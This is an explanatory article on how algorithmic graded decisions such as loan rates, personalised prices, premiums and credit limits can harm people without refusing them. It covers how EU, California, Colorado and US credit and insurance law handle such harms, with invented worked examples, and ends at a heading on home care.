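# Harms from graded AI decisions that stop short of outright denial

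## What is a graded decision, and how can it harm someone who is not refused?

A graded decision sets how much a person gets or pays, or on what terms, such as a price, an interest rate, a wage or hours of care. A binary decision has two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. Banks, employers, insurers and welfare agencies make both kinds. A bank can turn an applicant down, or lend to her at a higher rate. An agency can end a disabled man's benefit, or keep it but cut his hours of help at home. An employer can reject a candidate, or hire him for less than it would have paid someone else. Software now makes or guides many of these decisions, and it can leave a person worse off without refusing them anything.

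Research on the fairness of AI decisions has mostly looked at refusals. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object that the field tends to reduce a decision to a yes or a no. "Loan approved" or "job offered" leaves out the terms that the decision-maker also chose, such as the amount, duration and interest rate of the loan, or the hours and salary of the job. Many studies include these terms in their data but treat them as facts about the applicant, like income and savings.

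Graded decisions and yes-or-no decisions overlap. Scoring software usually produces a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default, and a separate rule turns that number into a decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) gives the example of bail, where a court might release every defendant whose risk score falls below a threshold. Without the threshold, the same score can be used to set the amount of bail. A graded decision can also amount to a refusal. If a lender quotes a high enough rate, the applicant will turn down the loan, but the lender will still have recorded an offer.

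*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an Atlanta man who came back from his honeymoon to find that his credit limit had dropped from $10,800 to $3,800, although he had not defaulted on any debt. He still had his card, and nobody had turned down a request from him, but he could borrow almost two thirds less on it.

### Some terms for talking about prices

Much of the argument over graded decisions is about prices and relies on two ideas from economics. A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price she would accept. Consumer surplus is the difference between that price and the price she pays, added up over all buyers, and is roughly what buyers gain from a market.

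A hypothetical shop with no competitors sells an item that costs it $2. Three buyers would pay at most $10, $7 and $4. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it profits most at $7. The $10 buyer then keeps a surplus of $3, the $7 buyer has no surplus, and the $4 buyer goes without the item. If the shop knew each buyer's limit, it could charge them $10, $7 and $4. All three would get the item, but total consumer surplus would fall from $3 to zero.

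That is an extreme form of personalised pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in many of the bills that would restrict it. Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time with demand, supply or rivals' prices, usually for all buyers alike. For example, a taxi fare may go up in the rain for everybody, whoever the passenger is. *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) is a glossary for shoppers who confuse the two.

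Either practice can use a pricing algorithm, software that sets or recommends prices from data. A seller or buyer can also give the job to an AI agent, a system usually built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting prices or closing deals, without approval for each step.

### Three kinds of harm

To call a price worse is to compare it with something. That something is the baseline, and different baselines pick out different harms.

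The clearest harm is that a person pays more, or earns less, than she otherwise would have. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) take as their baseline a market where sellers offer everyone the same product at the same price. They count it as harm when a seller uses an algorithm to exploit a buyer's lack of information or biased judgment, so that she pays too much even for something worth having. In their analysis, charging different people different prices generally helps buyers who are well informed and rational, and often hurts buyers who are not.

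A second harm is getting a worse result than people in another group. Majumdar and colleagues looked at 2017 mortgage records from New York and found no significant difference between women and men in how often the bank and the applicant came to an agreement, so a check of approvals alone would have missed the gap in loan size. Their model estimated that the women would have received loans about $29,000 larger had they been men. Most of that gap came through differences in income and other characteristics; with those held fixed, it was about $6,000.

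Finally, everyone can pay more because the general price level is higher. The baseline here is the competitive price, which results when each seller does the best it can for itself in a single round, taking rivals' prices as given. Economists call a price above that level supracompetitive. Sellers can keep prices supracompetitive by agreeing to do so, which is ordinary price fixing, or without any agreement or communication, which is tacit collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) is part of the research on whether pricing algorithms that run independently of one another can produce supracompetitive prices. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over a pricing scheme that the department said harmed millions of renters.

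A higher price for everyone involves no decision about any individual, and the software needs no information about the buyer. She has no file to correct, and she can't point to a neighbour who was treated better, because the neighbour pays the same.

These harms can also hide one another. Suppose sellers keep a price 15 per cent above the competitive level, and one of them gives a shopper a personal discount of 10 per cent. She pays less than other shoppers do, but still 3.5 per cent more than she would in a competitive market.

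Existing catalogues of algorithmic harm cover graded decisions unevenly. *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025) lists graded harms alongside refusals. Its chart includes higher insurance premiums for people of colour, which it classes as illegal, and higher car insurance premiums for night-shift workers, which it classes as typically legal but unfair. The chart has no entry for a price that rises for everyone, though Ezzell does not present the list as complete.

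### When a different price is no harm at all

Two people can pay different prices for good reasons, such as when one costs more to serve. Economists often exclude such cases from the term "price discrimination". Bourreau and de Streel (2018), in *The regulation of personalised pricing in the digital era*, reserve it for price differences that do not reflect differences in cost. Risk is also a cost, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accepts that credit and insurance prices have to depend on the individual to reflect the risk of lending to or insuring that person. If an insurer charged a reckless driver and a careful one the same premium, the careful driver would help pay for the reckless driver's crashes.

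Some price differences are discounts, such as student fares, which few people want to abolish. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a non-profit that works on privacy policy, notes that sellers often use customer data to attract, keep or reward customers. The $4 buyer in the invented shop gets the item only because the shop can charge her less than the others. According to the OECD's *Personalised pricing in the digital era*, personalised prices in real markets can also bring in buyers who will pay only a low price and whom sellers would otherwise leave out, though they can lower the total welfare of consumers.

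There is little evidence on how the gains and losses from personalised pricing add up. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concludes from the limited research that the practice probably raises business profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers become less likely to benefit as it grows more sophisticated. It adds that, in practice, sellers estimate willingness to pay imperfectly and most face competition. Critics think the trend is clear. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) described a shift, encouraged by consultants, away from prices based on production cost and competition and towards whatever a firm believes it can persuade each consumer to pay.

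So a list of unequal prices proves little by itself. Someone also has to establish what the price should have been, which is harder than for a refusal, where the alternative is approval.

### Two lenders

Counting refusals misses some of the harm, as an invented example shows. Two lenders each receive 10,000 applications from people who deserve a loan at the standard rate. Lender A's software wrongly refuses 200 of them, and each loses $1,500, perhaps because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Lender B's software refuses nobody, but it adds half a percentage point to the interest rate on 6,000 loans of $20,000, though neither cost nor risk justifies it. On a $20,000 loan, that is an extra $100 a year.

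| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 0 |
| People who lose money | 200 | 6,000 |
| Loss per person | $1,500, once | $100 a year |
| Total loss | $300,000, once | $600,000 a year |

An auditor who counts refusals finds 200 against 0 and gives lender B a clean bill of health. Yet lender B's customers together lose as much in six months as lender A's victims lose altogether. (The sum assumes that the borrowers still owe the full $20,000. If they repay as they go, the extra interest shrinks each year.)

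The example also gives a good reason to worry about refusals first. Each person whom lender A refuses loses fifteen times what a customer of lender B loses in a year. A sudden loss of $1,500 can mean missed rent, while many borrowers would hardly notice $100 spread over twelve months. Adding up dollars ignores this difference, and so does adding up errors. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report, observes that two algorithms with identical error rates can make their mistakes on very different people, with profoundly different effects on welfare. Someone who cares most about the worst-off individual could still prefer lender B after seeing the whole table.

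The verdict on lender B depends on why it charges the extra half point. If the half point matches a real difference in risk, there is no overcharge. If it pays for lending to the 200 people whom lender A turns away, it has an offsetting benefit, but on these figures that benefit is worth $300,000 once, against a cost of $600,000 every year.

Lender B's customers are unlikely to complain. Most will never learn that a lower rate was possible, and for those who do, a dispute would cost more than $100. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls these the knowledge gap problem and the threshold problem. She argues that EU law is poorly suited to address them because it relies so heavily on individuals to bring challenges.

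Lender B may still be within the law's reach. US law bans unfair commercial practices, and the FTC defined "unfair" in a 1980 policy statement. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. In a footnote, the FTC added that an injury may be substantial enough if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". Six thousand overcharges of $100 could plausibly count as such an injury, and the test does not require that anyone was refused.

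### The question and two answers

Many legal protections nevertheless impose duties only when an organisation makes a listed kind of decision about a particular person. These are decision-based rules. US credit law, for instance, requires an organisation to notify a person and give reasons when it takes an "adverse action", meaning a decision against them. Statutes differ on whether a worse price counts. The question is whether decision-based rules, and the explanations and reviews that come with them, cover the harms of graded decisions, and if not, whether anything else does.

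One view is that rules built around denial miss these harms and that other laws only partly fill the gap. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, takes this view of prices and wages based on personal data, after reviewing competition, consumer protection and privacy law. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) similarly argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules act mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, so they miss lawful effects that build up gradually across a population. The board is discussing ranking, recommendation and nudging, so its argument applies to price levels only by analogy. It also wants regulators to make better use of existing law before lawmakers add more.

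Opponents argue that existing law already covers whatever is really harmful. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, points out that the Sherman Antitrust Act forbids price fixing whether people or software coordinate it, and that civil rights statutes forbid charging people more because of race, religion or national origin. The R Street Institute, in *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing*, and the Center for Data Innovation also want authorities to enforce existing competition and consumer laws. The FTC partly supports this view. It says Congress has given it no power to prohibit personalised pricing outright, but that a seller probably breaks existing law if it personalises a price that shoppers reasonably expect to be the same for everyone and does not disclose this.

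The laws on NetChoice's list do not cover every case, though. A ban on price fixing targets agreements, and tacit collusion by definition involves none. A ban on charging people more because of their race does not protect a customer who is charged more because software detects that she is in a hurry.

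## Do privacy and AI laws treat a worse price as a decision?

Some privacy and AI laws treat a worse price as a decision, but usually only when the price is bad enough to keep a person from getting the product or service at all. Outside credit law, the main rules that apply to decisions are Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), California's regulations on automated decisions, and a Colorado statute, Senate Bill 26-189. Businesses must comply with the California and Colorado rules from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, but it also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

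### The GDPR and prices that shut someone out

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. EU data protection authorities read this as a ban with exceptions, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, explain their view and contest the decision.

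Both parts of the test exclude some prices. A decision is not solely automated if an employee weighs the software's suggestion against other information before setting the price, but it still is if the employee approves whatever the software suggests. Employees rarely review online prices, so the argument over those prices is mostly about their effects.

A graded decision can have a legal effect if it takes away something a contract already promises. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the ride-hailing company Ola's automated deductions from drivers' earnings. A quote to a new customer takes away no existing right, so Article 22 covers it only if it affects her as significantly as a legal effect would. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of such decisions, neither about a price: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without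 human involvement.

In 2017, the authorities wrote in draft guidelines that charging people different prices could have a significant effect if "prohibitively high prices effectively bar someone" from goods or services, according to *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. The authorities kept the sentence in the final version.

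The authorities gave the prohibitive price only as an example, and other examples in the guidelines are less extreme. In one, which resembles the case of the Atlanta man whose credit limit fell, a card company cuts a customer's limit because of data about other people who live nearby and use the same shops. In another, an insurer sets car premiums by monitoring how people drive. The authorities used that example to illustrate what a company must tell people about automated decisions, and they did not suggest that the premiums made insurance unaffordable for anyone. A regulator could cite these examples to treat a merely higher price as significant, but the guidelines' only sentence about pricing in general concerns prohibitive prices.

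Lawyers who advise businesses found that sentence hard to apply. The law firm Allen & Overy complained in its commentary, *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, that the authorities had not addressed how a company could tell whom a price would effectively exclude. The complaint is fair, because a car premium of €900 may stop one driver from insuring her car and merely annoy another, depending on their finances. The insurer may know nothing about those finances. It would have to collect more personal data to find out, and it would be odd for a privacy law to encourage that.

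A test of exclusion also suits personalised pricing poorly, because a seller who profits from knowing each customer's limit tries hard not to exclude anyone. The invented shop that knew its buyers' limits sold to all three, but left them no surplus. It would fail the test only by making a mistake, such as quoting $5 to the buyer whose limit was $4. The shop will break such a rule less often as its software gets better at estimating willingness to pay.

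The EU Court of Justice has since interpreted the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions in two important cases, and both began with a refusal. In the first, decided in December 2023, a bank had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

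So a graded output can be a decision under Article 22. But the Court found the effect significant because a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If a bank instead lent to everyone and used the score only to choose between 6 and 7 per cent interest, the difference on a €20,000 loan would be at most €200 a year. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle whether that is a significant effect.

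The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court said that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must examine the material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

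That kind of explanation would work well for prices. A driver could learn, for instance, that her address had added €40 to her premium. A refusal can matter under EU law even when the contract is worth only €10 a month, but it is unclear whether an overcharge of €10 a month would.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the general ban with a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The threshold of legal or similarly significant effects would stay, so an ordinary mark-up would be no easier to challenge than it is now. Sellers whose prices do meet the threshold would find it easier to justify the automation.

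### California: the loan counts, but perhaps not its rate

California's regulations apply to a "significant decision", meaning one that results in the "provision or denial" of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that Colorado's statute, unlike California's regulations, also covers decisions about prices and other terms. California's list omits insurance, groceries and fuel, which the California Privacy Protection Agency had included in an earlier draft of the regulations.

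Pay is a partial exception. The definition lists "compensation" alongside employment opportunities, so software that sets a worker's wage can make a significant decision. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of public comments and official replies, some businesses object that the rules could reach everyday software, including tools that determine eligibility for routine bonuses. The agency replies that the duties apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement.

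The word "provision" may also help some people who pay too much. Lender B, for example, overcharged borrowers without refusing any. If its software approves a loan and sets the rate in a single step, the decision results in the provision of a loan. On a literal reading, each borrower has the same rights as a rejected applicant. Those rights include advance notice, a chance either to opt out or to appeal to a human, and access to the system's output and information about how the lender used it.

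But lender B could use one program to approve the loan and another to set the rate, then argue that the second program neither provides nor denies the loan. The borrower's rights would then depend on how the lender had arranged its software, though she would pay the same half point either way.

The regulations also exempt many decisions because of who makes them. Smaller companies fall outside the underlying privacy statute. A company can avoid the rules by having a person make the decision, if that person understands the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Some commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that token human involvement would let influential systems avoid the rules, as they said had happened under New York City's law on hiring software. The agency disagreed, and said that analysing an output includes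 giving it the necessary time and resources.

Another commenter worried that the rules would cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency made no exception for these agents, so one that makes a significant decision has to meet the same requirements as any other software. The rules therefore cover an AI agent that screens tenants without human involvement, but not one that negotiates the price of a sofa, even if it gets customers to pay more, because furniture sales are not on the list of significant decisions.

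### Colorado: a worse price, if it limits access

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, includes prices in its definitions. It applies when software that processes personal data materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone. A company that uses such software must give notice that it does. If the person then suffers an "adverse outcome", the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role, and to explain the person's rights.

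A refusal is an adverse outcome, and so is a decision that "materially reduces or restricts" the provision of a service or someone's access to it. A worse price counts only if it is materially less favourable than the terms offered to "similarly situated consumers" and is also "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, or effectively deny" access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it.

The legal test therefore depends on the form a graded decision takes. If a benefits agency cuts a disabled man's home care from 40 hours a week to 25, it materially reduces a service, and he need not show that the cut is likely to deny him care altogether. A borrower whose rate goes up has to show an effect on her access to credit. Pay appears in both the clause about reductions and the clause about worse terms, so an employer and a worker could reasonably disagree about which test applies to a low salary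 offer.

Short descriptions of the law tend to omit the condition about access. The legislature's official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says consequential decisions concern access, eligibility and compensation. It doesn't mention price, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that loan rates were outside the law. The law firm Seyfarth describes consequential decisions as those that affect access, eligibility or "terms", which would lead someone who read only that description to conclude that the law covered all loan rates.

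Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August 2026 draft of the detailed rules, gives some indication of how bad a price has to be. The draft would have required a disclosure in two examples. In the first, a landlord's software sets a deposit of $2,500 for a three-bedroom flat because the tenant has little recent rental history. Other tenants paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for flats of the same size. In the second, a student applies for a scholarship worth up to full tuition plus room and board and gets half her tuition, or $16,850 in the first year.

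The deposit example is generous to tenants. The tenant got the flat, and her deposit was no higher than the most others had paid. The department did not explain how the deposit limited her access. Perhaps it thought that having to find another $1,000 before moving in would keep many people out of a flat, which is plausible. Or perhaps it was willing to apply the access condition loosely.

The baseline in that example is also open to argument. The Colorado Department of Law compared the tenant with everyone who had rented a flat of that size. The landlord could answer that only other tenants without recent rental history are similarly situated. If they all paid $2,500, the tenant's terms were no worse than theirs. If software sorts people finely enough, each person could be similarly situated only to people who got the same price.

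A voluntary provision in the same draft would have helped here by allowing companies to tell people the range of results, for instance the five most common outputs and the share of consumers who received each. A tenant who learned that most people had paid a $1,500 deposit would know she had something to complain about. Without such figures, she can learn little about how she compares from a letter that gives only her own deposit and the reason for it.

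Industry groups wanted a stricter reading. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, asked that a higher price alone never count. It gave medical billing and insurance rate-setting as cases where software influences a price without changing access to the service. The request follows the statute's wording closely, and it would also prevent people from receiving a great many letters about trivial sums, as they would if every price difference triggered a disclosure. But a condition tied to access is a crude way to select the important differences, because a $3,000 mark-up on a loan would go unreported if the borrower took the loan anyway.

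The department revised its draft in October, and the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter. The final text presumes that software materially influenced a decision if it produced a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the company looked at it before or while deciding. An employer who claims that a recruiter ignored the score now has to prove that. The presumption helps people who received a worse offer establish the software's part in the decision, but they still have to meet the condition about access.

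The statute lists seven areas of life in which decisions can be consequential: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. Only the entry for insurance expressly includes "pricing". An insurer's premium therefore seems to be a consequential decision even if it does not threaten anyone's access, although it can be an adverse outcome only if it does. But the statute treats insurers as complying if they are already subject to Colorado's insurance law on algorithms and outside consumer data, which leaves them largely free of its duties.

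The law does not cover most shopping, because clothes, flights and taxi rides belong to none of the seven areas. Even within those areas, it excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation". A bank that promotes a cheap loan to some customers and an expensive one to others could argue that it is only recommending products, even though a customer who never sees the cheap loan would pay the higher rate.

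After an adverse outcome, a person can have the company correct wrong data about her, but not its "opinions, predictions, scores". She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked for permission to refuse such reviews for some high-volume decisions, and gave denials of jobs and credit cards as examples. A company that doesn't think a credit card denial merits human review is unlikely to think a slightly higher rate does.

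Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The department also said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asked for a year's delay. The statement is also discouraging for consumers who are overcharged by small amounts, since few of these overcharges will look egregious individually.

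### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act can apply to an AI system whether or not the system makes a decision. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, and whoever builds or uses a system for one of them must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027.

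One entry on the list explicitly covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It applies whether or not the price affects a person's access to insurance, so a system that adds 3 per cent to someone's life insurance premium is covered just as much as one that doubles it. The list does not include car or home insurance, rents, fares or shop prices.

Other entries cover graded decisions without mentioning prices. Software that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk, whether the lender uses the result to refuse a loan or to set its rate. So are systems that help public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work relationships, which can include pay. However, a lender's software might not be covered if it estimates only how high a rate a borrower would tolerate, because that is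 her willingness to pay rather than her creditworthiness.

The Act gives a right to an explanation only to people affected by a decision that rests on a listed system's output, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A person who asks for an explanation therefore faces the GDPR's threshold again. An insurer may have to document and supervise a system that adds 3 per cent to a premium without owing the customer an explanation of the increase.

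### Three filters

These rules may set three conditions for protecting someone from a worse price. There must be a decision about an individual, the decision must rest on personal data, and it must affect the person's access to something. The rules apply these conditions to differing degrees.

| Rule | What triggers it | Decision about an individual | Personal data | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
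| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Required | Required | Not strictly required, but the guidelines' pricing example is a price that bars someone |
| California's regulations | Provision or denial of a listed service, without human involvement | Required | Required | Required, except that pay is listed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A decision in one of seven areas; further duties after an adverse outcome | Required | Required | Required for worse prices |
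| AI Act, high-risk list | A listed use of an AI system | Not required, though the uses in question concern individuals | No separate requirement | Not required |
| AI Act, explanation | A decision based on a listed system, with legal or similarly significant effects | Required | No separate requirement | Not strictly required |

Suppose a landlord's software infers that a tenant is in a hurry and quotes her a rent of $2,060 a month, 3 per cent more than the $2,000 it would quote anyone else. This mark-up is a decision about an individual and uses her data, but because she still takes the flat, it probably doesn't meet Colorado's condition. In Europe she would have to argue that losing $720 a year affects her significantly, and the AI Act's list does not include rents. California offers her the most protection, but only if the same software also approved her as a tenant and the landlord is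 big enough to fall under the privacy statute. If the mark-up were on a pair of shoes, she would have no realistic claim under any of these rules. Laws aimed at personalised pricing itself, such as New York's disclosure requirement, do not depend on whether she was denied access, but they still apply only if the seller used personal data.

Someone quoted a prohibitive premium has a stronger claim, at least in Europe. Suppose an insurer's software quotes a man $9,000 a year for health cover that it sells to others for $3,000, and he goes without. The GDPR guidelines describe this kind of price, and the AI Act lists health insurance, so he would have a good case for an explanation under both. In California he has no claim under the automated-decision rules, because they don't list insurance among the decisions they cover. In Colorado his premium fits the definition of an adverse outcome almost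 word for word, but the insurer is probably exempt. If the policy were for his car, the AI Act would not entitle him to an explanation either.

Finally, suppose that landlords across a city use software that raises every rent from $2,000 to $2,200, using only vacancy figures and market rents. This would cost 10,000 tenants $24 million a year, and some would have to move out because they couldn't afford the increase. The effect on access to housing would be larger than anything the mark-up on one hurried tenant could cause. But the software has made no decision about any of these tenants and has used no data about them. Colorado's clause on prices doesn't apply either, because it covers only "differentiated" terms that are worse than other people's, and here everyone's rent is the same. None of these rules would require the landlords to explain the increase to any tenant.

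## How do credit, insurance and benefits law handle worse terms?

Several older US laws protect people who got the loan, the policy or the care they applied for, but on worse terms. These laws are the best evidence that legal protection doesn't require a denial. Each law defines "worse" against its own baseline, which may be what the applicant asked for, what other customers got, what she would have got if the company had ignored some of her data, or what she had last year. The baseline largely determines who is protected.

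### Credit: the terms the applicant asked for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain adverse actions. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines adverse action in three parts, according to *Adverse Action*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions. A lender takes adverse action if it refuses credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms the applicant requested, if it worsens the terms of an existing account without doing the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class, or if it turns down a request for a higher limit.

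So the definition covers graded decisions as well as refusals. The cut in the Atlanta man's credit limit fits its second part, unless the card company cut the limits of a whole class of customers.

The first part has a large exception for counteroffers. Suppose a woman applies for $20,000 at 6 per cent and the lender offers her 7 per cent instead. If she declines, the lender has taken adverse action and owes her an explanation. If she accepts, there was no adverse action, so she has no right under Regulation B to know why she will pay about $200 more in the first year.

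The exception makes some sense because lenders and borrowers often settle on terms that neither first proposed, such as a larger down payment on a house. A rejection letter would also be odd for someone who has just borrowed the money. But acceptance is poor evidence that the terms were fair, because people who badly need a loan are less able to turn one down.

The baseline also depends on what the applicant requested. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, gives the interest rate as an example of a term an applicant might request. Many borrowers name no rate and just ask what a loan would cost. Lender B's customers, who each paid an unjustified extra half point, probably did that and then accepted the quote. If so, they would have no adverse action to complain of.

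### Credit: the terms other borrowers got

The Fair Credit Reporting Act fills part of this gap by requiring risk-based pricing notices. A lender must send one if, because of a credit report, it lends to a customer on terms materially less favourable than the best terms available to a substantial proportion of its customers. This requirement applies whether or not the customer accepted the offer.

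Regulators thought many lenders could not feasibly compare every borrower's terms with everyone else's, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *An Overview of the Risk-Based Pricing Implementing Regulations*. The CFPB's *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices* therefore offers shortcuts. In one, the lender finds the credit score that about 40 per cent of its borrowers exceed and sends a notice to everyone below it. A lender that gives its best rate to 80 per cent of borrowers can set a lower cutoff, so that only about 20 per cent get notices. Borrowers without a score always get a notice.

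Lenders that sort customers into price tiers can use another shortcut. Under it, a lender with rates of 8, 10, 12 and 14 per cent must notify everyone who pays 10 per cent or more. A lender with nine tiers must notify people in the six most expensive. Separately, a lender that checks an existing customer's credit report and raises her rate because of it must tell her.

Lender B had two rates, and 6,000 of its 10,000 borrowers paid the higher one. If it set those rates from credit reports and used the tier method, all 6,000 would get a notice. If it compared terms directly instead, it could argue that half a point is not material. It would owe no notice if its software added the half point because of how customers behaved on its own website, since the credit report would not have caused the higher rate. The score shortcut can also send notices to the wrong people, because it selects borrowers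 with low scores, who may not be the ones who paid more.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1022.73 Content, form, and timing of risk-based pricing notices*, the notice must state that the borrower's terms "may be less favorable" than those offered to people with better credit histories, and encourage her to check her credit report. It need not include the better rate, so she cannot tell whether her credit history is costing her $20 or $2,000. The regulators explained in the Federal Register (2009) that the notice's primary purpose was to make credit reports more accurate by prompting people to look for mistakes.

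Lenders can also avoid having to work out which applicants got worse terms. According to the Federal Register's summary, the rules exempt a lender that gives the consumer her credit score along with information that puts it in context, so a lender can simply send every applicant a letter containing both. All its customers then learn their scores, which is useful, but those who paid more do not learn that from the letter.

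### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB changed three parts of Regulation B with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the rule, the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, which challenge a policy that looks neutral but does more harm to one group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not address adverse action, so lenders still owe the same notices.

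The change matters more for what a borrower can do after she learns that her rate is high. If a pricing formula produces an unintended racial gap in interest rates, the CFPB no longer regards the gap alone as a violation of the Act. Mortgage borrowers can still bring claims over such gaps under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows them. In *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Cooley describes the rule as one of several moves by the Trump administration to curb the supervision and enforcement of fair-lending law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule on 27 May but did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop it from taking effect on 21 July.

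### Insurance: the quote without the credit report

For insurance, the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines adverse action to include "an increase in any charge". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the insurer Safeco had quoted two new applicants more than its best rate without sending them adverse action notices. Safeco argued that a first quote could not be an increase because a new customer has no earlier premium to compare it with.

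The Court disagreed. It accepted the federal government's example of a petrol station owner who charges drivers he dislikes more than the posted price. Such a driver pays an increased price even on his first purchase there.

The Court then had to decide which price to use as the baseline. The government and the applicants proposed the rate for someone with the best possible credit score. GEICO, another insurer in the case, proposed the rate the same applicant would have got if the insurer had not considered her credit. GEICO already calculated this rate by substituting a "neutral" score for the real one. The Court chose GEICO's baseline, reasoning that people have a practical need to hear about a credit report only when it has cost them money.

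In an invented example, an insurer would charge each of four drivers $1,000 if it ignored credit, and $800 with a perfect score.

| Driver | Quote | Notice under the Court's baseline ($1,000) | Notice under the government's baseline ($800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor credit | $1,150 | Yes | Yes |
| Credit report makes no difference | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Perfect credit, but the report contains a mistake | $950 | No | Yes |
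| Perfect credit, accurate report | $800 | No | No |

The third driver overpays by $150 because of someone else's mistake, and nobody has to tell him. The Court acknowledged this loophole but thought it would be worse to require a notice for every customer who missed the best rate. Most customers miss it, and notices sent to nearly everyone would "go the way of junk mail". The Court also said it did not know how often the loophole would affect people.

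Justice Stevens objected that federal law lets an insurer choose its own neutral score, and he expected insurers to set it low, at the level of someone with no credit history. In the example, an insurer that treated $1,200 as the neutral price would owe the first driver no notice either, though she would still pay $1,150. An insurer that rejects everyone without a credit report would have no neutral price at all, so it could never owe a notice for an expensive quote. Stevens had the stronger argument, because a baseline is a weak check on a seller who can move it.

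GEICO's method is still valuable because software can use it to calculate how much worse an offer is. An insurer can run its pricing program with and without the credit data and record the difference in dollars. Lawmakers could require the same test for an address or a shopping history. The test would work less well where the remaining data can predict the data that was removed, because the price calculated without the credit score would still include some of its effect. The test also can't show whether $1,000 was a fair price to begin with.

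After the first sale, the Court switched the baseline to the customer's previous premium. The first driver gets no second notice if she renews at $1,150. The fourth gets a notice if worse credit raises his premium to $900, although that is still below the neutral price. (Britain's ban on loyalty penalties instead compares a renewing customer's price with a new customer's.) Both insurers won. GEICO had quoted its applicant the rate he would have got with a neutral score, and Safeco had misread the law, but not recklessly.

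### Care at home: last year's hours

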